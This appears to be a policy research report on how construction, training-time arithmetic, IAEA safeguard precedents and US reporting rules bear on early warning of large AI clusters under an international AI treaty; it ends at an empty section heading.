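Some builders avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Cleanview credits mobile gas generators with helping xAI finish Colossus 1 in four months. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just over the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. On-site power doesn't always make the whole project faster. Abilene relies heavily on gas turbines and took 29 months to reach 1 GW, while New Carlisle, which uses the grid, took 25. For a treaty, the main effect of on-site power is to remove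 an early clue, because others can't find an application for a large grid connection if the company never makes one.

Cooling and electrical equipment can take longer to install than the building takes to put up. A developer in New Jersey planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. According to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, the shell went up remarkably fast, but suppliers delivered late and workers were still installing chillers in mid-December, nine months after the announcement. They estimate that the full 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

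Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a large data centre takes one to three years, so a company can order chips well after it breaks ground. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained that he might have to leave chips in storage for lack of powered buildings, in remarks reprinted in Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter. Epoch thinks three months was enough to install 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in Abilene's first building.

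A rich builder can hire more workers. Thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene for a year. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a figure of 7,500 construction jobs for Hyperion.

Sources disagree on whether bigger projects take longer. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product, because the builder eventually needs new power plants and chip factories as well. SynMax finds that large American sites are now built as fast as small ones, and that the median construction time has fallen by five months. The two findings can be reconciled, because SynMax times projects that have already broken ground, while much of Epoch's extra year is spent on planning, permits and suppliers. A trigger at ground-breaking would miss that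 earlier period, so states couldn't count on getting more warning from a gigawatt site than from a small one.

### From running chips to a trained model

Take a cluster that runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. At 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 101,000 H100s, or roughly Colossus 1 when it opened. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed, which leaves 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Then:

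10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take five times as long, about 145 days. xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, was roughly that size.

Epoch defines an H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most leading developers now train in 8-bit. The switch to 8-bit barely changes how many H100-equivalents a site has, but it halves the training time.

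Newer chips also provide more computing power per megawatt. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 needed 139 MW of IT power, or about 1.4 kW each. Colossus 2, with newer Nvidia chips, needs 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. The chips planned for the Texas site that Epoch AI calls *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* need 0.39 kW. A gigawatt of IT power therefore supports about 720,000 H100s, or the equivalent of 1.2 million with the chips at Colossus 2 and 2.6 million with those planned for Shackelford.

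In June 2026, Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power and ran at 2.20 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The table repeats the calculation for this site and for Shackelford as planned, again at 40%.

| Cluster | IT power | Top speed (FLOP/s) | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100s, 16-bit | 140 MW | 10^20 | 29 days | 145 days | 289 days |
| 101,000 H100s, 8-bit | 140 MW | 2 × 10^20 | 14 days | 72 days | 145 days |
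| Colossus 2 in June 2026, 8-bit | 946 MW | 2.20 × 10^21 | 1.3 days | 6.6 days | 13 days |
| Shackelford as planned, 8-bit | 1,400 MW | 7.17 × 10^21 | 10 hours | 2 days | 4 days |

These are minimum times, calculated for a whole site training one model without interruption. Three companies use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI cautions that operators may divide a site among many jobs. With a third of the chips, a run the size of Grok 4 would take about three weeks.

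Developers also tend to use faster clusters to train larger models. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run of 10^28 FLOP at Colossus 2 would last more than four months, but it would pass 10^26 FLOP on the second day and 10^27 in the second week. If the treaty's limit is a fixed number of FLOP, inspectors get little time after the cluster is powered on, however long the full run lasts.

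Training accounts for more of the warning time at smaller sites that are built faster. Abilene's first building took 16 months to build and could then train a model the size of Grok 4 in about two months, so construction made up nearly 90% of the warning time. Colossus 1 took just over four months to build. The same training run there would have taken more than two months in 8-bit precision, so over a third of the warning time would have come after power-on.

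Large sites open in phases, so the date a site reaches a full gigawatt is the wrong one to plan around. The first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of that size in 26 days. xAI could have finished such a run in mid-November 2025, less than nine months after land clearing and seven months before the site reached 946 MW. If a response takes 10 months, as in the earlier example with prompt reporting, one triggered by ground-breaking would have come too late at both Colossus sites. At Abilene and New Carlisle, it would have been complete with about six months to spare.

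### Growth without a new building site

Some expansions take as long as new sites. Epoch expects the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle to take 22 months from visible foundations to operation. Other expansions are much faster. xAI doubled the capacity of Colossus 2 between October 2025 and April 2026, then doubled it again in ten weeks. Images from January showed one new set of cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction, so an observer would have had three to five months' notice of the added capacity. However, new fans and chillers at a site that is already running are easier to miss than a newly cleared field.

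Some growth leaves no visible trace. In July 2025, xAI added 30,000 newer chips inside Colossus 1. An operator can also replace old chips. At the power figures above, replacing H100s with the chips planned for Shackelford would give about 3.6 times the computing power for the same electricity, if the building's cooling could be adapted. Microsoft has instead linked existing sites. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network that lets data centres in different states train one model together, in weeks instead of several months. The two Fairwater sites together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

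A developer can also take over another company's cluster. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, and Epoch assumes that it had started by 1 June. Anthropic gained 276,000 H100-equivalents in under a month without any new construction. Companies can also move a larger share of the compute they already control to training. Epoch argued that this could let leading labs keep scaling up their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if construction slowed.

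Construction is therefore most useful as a warning when a state is building its first large cluster. Once a state has several, the total compute it already has running is a better guide to what it could train next month than a new building site is.

*Post-training*, the additional training that developers give a model after its first long run, further weakens the link between construction and capability. It often involves having the model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. Post-training delays the finished product, which adds some warning, but developers can also use it to improve an existing model on chips they already run. The MIRI draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP, which 101,000 H100s working in 8-bit would reach in 21 minutes. Much of post-training consists of running copies of the model, which requires less communication between chips than the first run does, so a developer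 can spread it over several smaller sites.

Running a finished model for users, or *inference*, needs no training period. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. At the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. Even at 10% of its top speed, Colossus 2 could produce about 1.1 billion tokens a second, enough for 11 million copies writing 100 tokens a second each. A state could download a published model instead of training its own. If other states are worried about millions of AI workers rather than a new model, their warning time ends on the day the chips are switched on.

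## Have nuclear safeguards tied a state's duties to a decision to build?

Yes, two IAEA rules do this. One suspends most safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material, and the version in use since 2005 ends the suspension when the state decides to build a nuclear facility. This is the closest precedent for moving a state to a higher AI treaty tier before its compute is running, because the decision alone increases the state's duties. The other rule sets the date by which a state must report a planned facility. It is relevant here mainly because Iran has disputed it since 2007, which shows how such a rule fares when a state doesn't want to follow it.

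### Lighter duties for states with little nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Part II of the standard safeguards agreement sets out the procedures, including those for records, reports, plant designs and inspections. Most of this is wasted effort in a country whose only uranium is in a university laboratory. According to Arms Control Today's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* (2020), the IAEA designed the *small quantities protocol* in the early 1970s to avoid spending its resources on states with almost nothing to inspect. The protocol is added to the safeguards agreement and suspends most of Part II until the state no longer qualifies for the protocol.

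In effect, states with a working protocol form a lower tier and states under the full procedures form an upper one. A state moves up without a vote, because the suspension of those procedures ends when the state meets one of the conditions in the text.

The original text, from 1974, had two such conditions. The suspension ended if the state's nuclear material exceeded certain limits (one kilogram for plutonium, which is an eighth of a significant quantity), or if the state had nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor or an enrichment plant. Both conditions depended on nuclear material the state already had, so a government could build a whole reactor and stay in the lower tier until the fuel arrived.

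In September 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors recognised the protocol as a weakness in the safeguards system. The revised text, printed in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), keeps the limits on material but replaces the condition about material in a facility with one that ends the suspension once the state "has taken the decision to construct or authorize construction of a facility".

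| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005–2006) |
|---|---|---|
| The suspension ends when the state | exceeds the material limits, or has nuclear material in a facility | exceeds the material limits, or decides to build or authorise a facility |
| Kind of trigger | Present-state | Present-state for material, forward-looking for facilities |
| Initial report on all nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
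| IAEA inspections | Suspended | Allowed |

The new condition is workable because the state must also notify the IAEA as soon as it has decided to build, or sufficiently in advance of exceeding the material limits, whichever comes first. According to the protocol, this gives the state and the IAEA time to agree on the *Subsidiary Arrangements*, the technical rules for applying safeguards in that state. Preparations for oversight therefore start before there is anything dangerous to oversee.

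The last two rows of the table matter as much as the trigger. Under the original text, a state stayed in the lower tier as long as it had little nuclear material, but it didn't have to report how much it had. The IAEA had no right to inspect it either, so the agency couldn't tell which states should have moved up. Under the revised text, states must file an initial report and the IAEA can inspect them, though most other procedures remain suspended. An AI treaty would need similar rules for its lower tier. If lower-tier states had no duties, other members would have to rely on satellite images and news reports to find out which states were about to leave the tier.

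The precedent is a weaker guide to how heavy the early duties should be. A state that has just decided to build its first reactor has no fuel for it, so the full procedures initially give its officials and the inspectors little to do. The state in this report's opening example already has 20,000 chips running when it graduates, so moving up early would be a much greater burden, because it would have to let resident inspectors into working data centres straight away. The protocol also has no clause that restores the suspension if the state later cancels its reactor. That is tolerable while the duties are light, but would be harder to accept with duties as heavy as these.

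### How Saudi Arabia left the lower tier

Saudi Arabia concluded its small quantities protocol in 2005, the year the IAEA's Board changed the rules, and was the last state to get the original text. By 2020 it was building its first reactor, a small research reactor in Riyadh, and planned two large power reactors, but neither the construction nor the plans affected its status under the protocol. In September 2020 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the original text "simply not adequate" and urged the 31 states that still had it to amend or give up their protocols.

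The Saudi energy minister announced in September 2023 that the kingdom had decided to give up its protocol, but gave no date. The research reactor was then nearly complete, and loading it with nuclear material would have ended the suspension anyway, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The kingdom sent the IAEA a formal request in July 2024 and aimed to complete the remaining arrangements by the end of December, according to VOA's *Saudi Arabia plans to allow tougher nuclear oversight by IAEA this year* (2024). The exchange of letters that ended the protocol took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024).

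Under the revised text, the suspension would have ended when Saudi Arabia decided to build the research reactor. Construction was under way by mid-2020, so this would have happened at least four years before the country changed status.

The Saudi case also gives a rough measure of response time. A willing state with one small, unfinished reactor took 15 months to go from announcement to full duties, including five or six months after its formal request. The IAEA had been in talks with Riyadh for years before the announcement. The earlier AI example allowed nine months for members to decide on graduation and arrange access. That looks optimistic by comparison, although a treaty that settled the arrangements in advance could be faster.

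However, Saudi Arabia never had the revised text, so its case does not test the revised trigger. It gave up its protocol voluntarily before the original trigger applied. It did so after years of pressure, when other governments feared a regional arms race and the Saudi crown prince had said the kingdom would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did. A state with the same plans and less attention from abroad might well have waited until it loaded the fuel.

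### Why some states still have the original text

The Board stopped approving new protocols based on the original text. It could not rewrite the protocols already in force, because each is an agreement between one state and the IAEA, so it authorised the director general to exchange letters with every state that had one. The revised text applies only to the states that agreed to it.

Twenty years later, on 30 June 2025, 13 states still had the original text and 86 had the revised one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had switched in the preceding twelve months.

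The IAEA can put only mild pressure on states that still have the original text. Every year it publishes a conclusion on whether each state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but it now draws none for these states because it says it has too little information. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175. The other 15 all had the original text. The lack of a conclusion may embarrass a government, but it doesn't oblige the government to act.

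Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore do well to include a forward-looking trigger from the start, because the states closest to moving up a tier would have the most reason to refuse one added later. Negotiators could also let a majority of members amend the trigger for everyone, though many governments would hesitate to join a treaty that allowed this.

The IAEA also has a way to treat states differently that needs no new consent. For states that have accepted its broadest inspection rights and have a clean record, its staff estimate how long it would take them to complete each possible route to weapons material. They class routes of two years or less as near-term, two to five years as medium-term, and five years or more as long-term, and shorter routes get more inspection. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied this method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of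 visits did not increase.

The IAEA routinely uses this breakout-time reasoning to decide how closely to look at each state. The state's legal duties stay the same, so nobody has to agree to a change of tier. An AI inspectorate could similarly visit a state more often as its new cluster neared completion, if the treaty had already given the inspectorate the right to visit.

### When a state must report a planned plant

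The safeguards agreement says only that a state must provide design information for a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters it. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline. In Iran's 1976 arrangements, the information was due "normally no later than 180 days" before the plant was scheduled to receive nuclear material.

The 180-day rule did not give the IAEA enough time to plan and prepare safeguards, according to Acton (2009) in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*. Albright and Giveh (2024), in *Darkhovin Nuclear Power Reactor*, add that a plant might be finished, or even operational, before the notice was due. A state could install its centrifuges and spin them empty without telling anyone, and if it then decided to make a bomb, it would have a tested plant that no inspector had seen.

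The Board changed the rule in 1992. *Modified Code 3.1* requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. The state then adds detail as the project moves through design, construction and commissioning. The Board used the same test in 2005 when it revised the small quantities protocol.

Most governments seem to have found the modified code acceptable. States adopt it by exchanging letters with the IAEA, and Acton reported in 2009 that every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had done so. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not applying the code in June 2026. A duty to report plans is therefore realistic for most states,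 including many with large civilian industries.

### Iran accepts the rule and then drops it

Iran accepted the modified code by letter on 26 February 2003, shortly after other governments learned of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. On 29 March 2007 it wrote that it would go back to the 180-day version. Two weeks later it cited that change when it refused an inspection of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. Iran argued that inspectors had no reason to visit because it didn't yet owe design information for a plant at such an early stage.

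The change mattered most for Iran's second enrichment plant, near Qom and now known as Fordow, which Iran disclosed to the IAEA on 21 September 2009. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it "perfectly legal". That would have been a plausible defence if the 180-day rule had still applied and the plant was more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material. Under the modified code, Iran should have reported the plant before construction began.

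The United States claimed that Iran had started building before March 2007, while the modified code was still in force even by Iran's account. Acton urged the IAEA to check this date but argued that Iran was in breach either way, because it had no right to drop the code. On 30 September 2009, the IAEA's director general also said that Iran had violated its obligations. If the American claim is right, proper reporting would have warned other states at least 30 months earlier than Iran did.

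The dispute over the Darkhovin reactor, a planned 360-megawatt power station in southwest Iran, has lasted longer. The IAEA first asked for its preliminary design in 2007, after learning of the plan. Iran supplied it in September 2009, and the IAEA noted that the design was late and asked for clarifications. Iran didn't provide them before the JCPOA took effect in January 2016. In that deal, Iran promised to apply the modified code in full, but it stopped applying it again on 23 February 2021.

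In November 2023, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that workers would start excavating for the main building within days. The IAEA saw the excavation in satellite images in December and asked for updated design information on 5 February 2024. Iran replied two days later that the modified code was suspended and that it would provide information on new facilities "in due time". It also said it was no longer prepared to look for a compromise. Iran said in 2023 that it had chosen sites for the new reactors it has announced, but the IAEA has not received early design information for any of them.

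### The legal argument

In 2007, Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the modified code, and in 2024 it maintained that the 180-day version was still its only legal obligation. Iran has defended its withdrawal from the Additional Protocol, a separate set of inspection rules, on different grounds. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) cites an act of parliament and the right to stop performing JCPOA commitments after other parties failed to keep theirs. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the modified code on the same day, but the IAEA considers the code a duty under the safeguards agreement, which does not depend on the JCPOA.

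Since 2007, the IAEA has maintained that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement does not let either side change the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) repeats this position. Acton adds the more damaging point that Iran never asked its parliament to ratify the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and has since changed them many times without ratification. If ratification were necessary, the 180-day rule that Iran prefers would be no more valid than the rule it rejects.

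The IAEA therefore has a much stronger argument than Iran on whether Iran could go back to the old code, but its argument about how serious the breach is is weaker. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), prepared six months before Iran revealed the Qom plant, called Iran's conduct inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it difficult to conclude that following the old code's 180-day rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. The agreement requires design information only "as early as possible", and the IAEA had accepted the old code as meeting that requirement for about 22 years. At the time, more than 60 states with the original small quantities protocol, and 27 with no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, were not bound by anything like the modified code.

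The adviser also conceded that a finding of non-compliance doesn't oblige the Board to take any particular action. The Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the IAEA can't verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, but it must first consider how much assurance the existing safeguards give and allow the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. A missing design document for an empty building site falls far short of the standard for reporting a state.

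The adviser gave Iran no such latitude on inspections. Code 3.1 governs when a state must hand over a design, but a separate article gives the IAEA a continuing right to verify designs it already has, whatever the stage of construction and whether or not the plant contains nuclear material. Visits during construction let inspectors check that the plant is not being built with a hidden way to divert material. Iran's refusal to allow inspection at Arak was therefore inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

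The IAEA now also takes a stricter position on the code than the adviser did. Its June 2026 report describes Iran's failure to apply the code as contrary to the safeguards agreement. The obvious way for an AI treaty to avoid this argument is to put the trigger in its main text. Negotiators would be tempted to leave it to a technical annex, because annexes are easier to revise and compute thresholds go out of date quickly. They could put only the number of chips in the annex, and keep the duty to report a decision to build and the consequence of not reporting it in the main text.

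### When did Iran decide to build Darkhovin?

Even if Iran and the IAEA had agreed on which rule applied, they would still have had to work out when Iran decided to build at Darkhovin. France was to build two reactors there but pulled out after the 1979 revolution. China agreed to build two in the early 1990s and pulled out in 1995. Iran then decided to design one itself. The table, drawn mostly from Albright and Giveh, lists the events in that last attempt that might count as the decision.

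| Date | Event | Case for treating it as the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Iranian engineers began the conceptual design | Weak: countries design many plants they never build |
| By 2007 | The IAEA learned of the plan and asked for the design | Fairly strong: officials had said publicly by early 2009 that the government had decided to build |
| September 2009 | Iran submitted a preliminary design, with construction to start in 2011 | Strong: a formal notice with dates |
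| December 2022 | Eslami visited the site and said the reactor would take about eight years | Strong: Iranian media reported the start of construction |
| August 2023 | Satellite images showed site clearing | Certain, but late |
| December 2023 | The IAEA saw excavation at the reactor site | Certain, but later still |

The earliest and latest dates are 18 years apart. The IAEA chose an early one. It asked for the design in 2007, and in 2009 its legal adviser relied on officials' public statements. That reading was legally reasonable but a poor forecast of construction. The design was only about 54% complete in 2018, and Iran abandoned an earlier excavation for the same reactor because it had filled with water. If a treaty had moved Iran up a tier at the announcement, Iran would have had the heavier duties for at least 14 years before the current excavation.

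At the Qom plant, by contrast, Iran kept its decision to build secret, and outsiders could only argue about when construction had started. A decision leaves no physical trace, and the state that made it holds the documents. Inspectors can usually date the clearing, excavation and concrete work that follow. A rule based on the decision is still useful, because once digging is visible, a state that has not reported its decision is in breach. But other states should plan on learning of a hostile state's decision only when they see the site, and should calculate their warning time from then.

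### An enrichment plant with no known address

Iran reported a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The same day, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in nine days later. No inspector has seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

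The IAEA has tried to get at least part of the information that the report should have given it. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks and the continuing threats. It repeated this four days later, when the IAEA asked to examine the plant's design and inspect the site. On 18 February, the IAEA wrote that it could also examine the design somewhere else, such as the atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran again on 28 February. By November, inspectors had visited only one Iranian facility since the 2025 war, the Bushehr power plant.

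In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). It also asked the IAEA to keep Iran's information confidential, after Washington offered up to $20 million for details of the country's nuclear programme. At the IAEA Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

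Iran withheld early design information for years before it was bombed, so the attacks can't explain its whole record. Still, its complaint reflects a real drawback of early reporting. A government may worry that telling inspectors where a plant will stand will also help an enemy target it. AI treaties could create the same worry, since a state that took the MIRI draft's "Protective Actions" seriously would have a reason to hide its building plans. But large data centres are hard to hide, so secrecy would help such a state less than it helped Iran at Qom.

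### Applying the two reporting rules to data centres

Requiring states to report at the decision to build would give less extra notice for data centres than for reactors, because data centres take much less time to build. Eslami expected Darkhovin to take eight years, so reporting at the decision would have given over seven years more notice than the 180-day rule. For the data centres described earlier, the difference is far smaller, and in one case there is none. The table shows when notice would have been due if the deadline were 180 days before start-up.

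| Site | First work to first large phase | 180-day notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 4 months | 2 months before the first work |
| Colossus 2 | 8 months | 2 months after the first work |
| Stargate Abilene | 16 months | 10 months after the first work |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 33 months | 27 months after the first work |

For the fastest builder, the 180-day rule would have been stricter than a duty to report at the decision to build. To comply at Colossus 1, xAI would have had to give notice before starting work on the building, or finish the site and wait about two months before switching it on. A fixed notice period guarantees the same warning however fast a company builds, because a company that finishes early must wait, while reporting at the decision guarantees only as much warning as construction takes.

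A treaty could combine both triggers, requiring notice when a state decides to build or a fixed period before start-up, whichever is earlier. The period should match the response time. If a response takes nine months, as in the earlier example, 180 days would be about three months too short. The period would also have to end on the date the chips start working. A state could still break the rule by switching them on early, so inspectors would need some way to detect this.

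The phrase "construct or authorize construction" is harder to apply to data centres. Governments either build nuclear reactors themselves or license them, so every reactor involves an official act by the state. A private company may need only a building permit from a county or town to build a data centre, and the national government may not know about the project. To notify an inspectorate of such projects, a state that accepted this trigger would first need a domestic law requiring companies to report their plans.

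## Which laws have reached computing clusters that were only planned?

The three measures that came closest to covering planned clusters were American, and none is in force. A 2023 executive order required companies to report large clusters they were acquiring or developing. A 2024 proposal would have covered clusters that companies planned to start on within six months, but the government never finalized it. Export controls issued in January 2025 capped the number of AI chips that most countries could buy. The European Union and California also have laws that cover future plans, but those laws apply to training runs rather than clusters.

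| Measure | Earliest point it reached | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Acquiring or developing a cluster | A report to the US government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed Commerce rule (2024) | Planning to do so within six months | A notice, then questions | Never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Applying to export chips | Approval or refusal | Rescission announced May 2025 |
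| EU AI Act (2024) | Learning that a training run will pass 10^25 FLOP | A notice and safety duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Starting a run meant to pass 10^26 FLOP | Safety duties | In force |

### Acquiring, developing and possessing a cluster

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence.

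Companies had to report their current and planned training, their security measures and the results of safety tests if they were "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" *dual-use foundation models*, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This second duty applied even to data centre owners who trained no models.

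The three verbs apply at different times. A company possesses a cluster only once it has the machines. It can start acquiring one by signing a purchase contract, months before the chips arrive, and developing one presumably includes building the data hall. On a natural reading, the order therefore covered committed compute.

The order's technical conditions, however, suggest that it did not cover planned clusters. Until Commerce wrote its own conditions, the duty applied to any cluster that "has a set of machines" in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Because a building site has no machines, its owner could have argued that there was nothing to report yet. Commerce could have replied that the word "develop" would then have no purpose.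 The order also mentioned intent and planned activities for models, but for clusters it required only their existing location and power.

A separate clause required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. No other part of section 4.2 would have given the US government information about computing power used by foreign companies.

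### Six months ahead, four times a year

Commerce sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). An American company would have had to email a notice if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run above 10^26 operations or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold. Commerce thought at most 15 companies would qualify.

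Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Commerce would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. If Commerce asked for clarification, the company had to reply within seven days. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

Each notice covered the next six months and the next notice came three months later, so a company that planned far enough ahead would have reported an activity three to six months before it began. The amount of warning depends on which activity counts. If developing a cluster starts with work on the site, the state in the earlier example, whose new data centre takes two years to build, would give notice 27 to 30 months before the chips were switched on. If only taking possession counts, the notice would arrive three to six months before the company received the cluster, which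 is too late for a response that takes nine months. The proposal didn't define "developing", so under a treaty that copied its wording, most of the warning time would depend on how that word was interpreted.

The six-month window also gives less warning when companies build fast. A company that committed to a project just after a filing date and started work at once would not have had to give notice for almost three months. By then, a site built as fast as Colossus 1, which took four months, would have been nearly three-quarters done.

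The proposal raised the network speed threshold in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded machines joined by slower links. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. This might have brought in companies that train one model across several sites, as Microsoft does, although the proposal still referred to "data center networking", which may mean only the links inside a building. In both versions the machines had to be *transitively* connected, meaning that if one machine is linked to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster.

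Neither version specified the number format for the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which could decide whether a site was covered. The 100,000 H100s that xAI first ran at Colossus 1 reach 9.9 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, 1% below the threshold, but about twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. Commerce did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that companies had to ignore *sparsity*, a hardware shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed by skipping zeros.

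The questions that would follow a notice were mostly about models. The proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as copied in AGORA, listed four topics, and none mentioned clusters. The list also omitted clusters' location and total computing power, which the executive order required companies to report. Commerce could still have asked about clusters, because its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, but a company would not have known in advance what it had to disclose about a building site.

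### What companies and campaigners objected to

Most industry objections concerned the workload. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. The Commerce Department had estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which CCIA called a vast underestimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) attributes part of the workload to the need to involve the business teams that forecast customer demand for computing power.

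Annual reports would have been cheaper but would have given much less early warning. If each report covered only the next six months, a company would not have to mention a project planned for seven months after its report. A company as fast as xAI could then start and finish a cluster before the next report was due. Twice-yearly reports would close this gap for projects planned in time to be reported, though some notices would arrive only as the work began. MIRI (2024) accordingly supported quarterly notices and said that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient.

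MIRI also proposed that companies send an extra notice, perhaps within one business week, whenever they departed from their stated plans, because AI progresses so fast that developers struggle to know what they will be doing in six months. It also wanted the list of question topics to cover clusters, including details of planned upgrades, new sites, power infrastructure and long-term electricity contracts. These details would help a treaty body more than a bare statement of intent, because inspectors could check many of them against permits and satellite images.

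Several groups asked whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported and was simply running. The wording suggests not, since "coming into possession" happens once, whereas the executive order had covered anyone who possessed a cluster. But Commerce also wrote that companies would keep filing for as long as they met the reporting requirements. CCIA suggested that they should only have to confirm that the cluster was still operating. A treaty would need at least that confirmation, because a state's tier depends on all its compute, not just this year's additions.

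SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, objected to emailing such sensitive material. It warned that emailing an encrypted attachment and its password separately still creates significant risks if an intruder gets into the inbox. The danger is greater for building plans shared with other governments, as Iran's complaints about early reporting show.

Some critics objected to the proposed rule in principle. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from a technology policy institute, argued that officials should judge risk by what a model can do instead of by computing power alone. That is reasonable for finished models but offers no way to assess a planned cluster. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called the proposal an abuse of emergency powers and wanted it withdrawn. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce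 Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought this legal argument weak, because Congress has defined "national defense" broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes unrelated to weapons production. Bullock conceded that the government had mostly used this power for one-off surveys and that indefinite reporting was new.

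Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies most affected, did not oppose compulsory reporting as such. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports every six months, more time to answer and tighter definitions, while OpenAI wanted limits on what the Commerce Department could collect and how it could use the answers.

Others wanted the government to check the reports. Under the reporting requirements as proposed, Commerce would have had only the companies' own word for their plans. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a register of large collections of chips in the United States, with chip-makers reporting big purchases.

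### After January 2025

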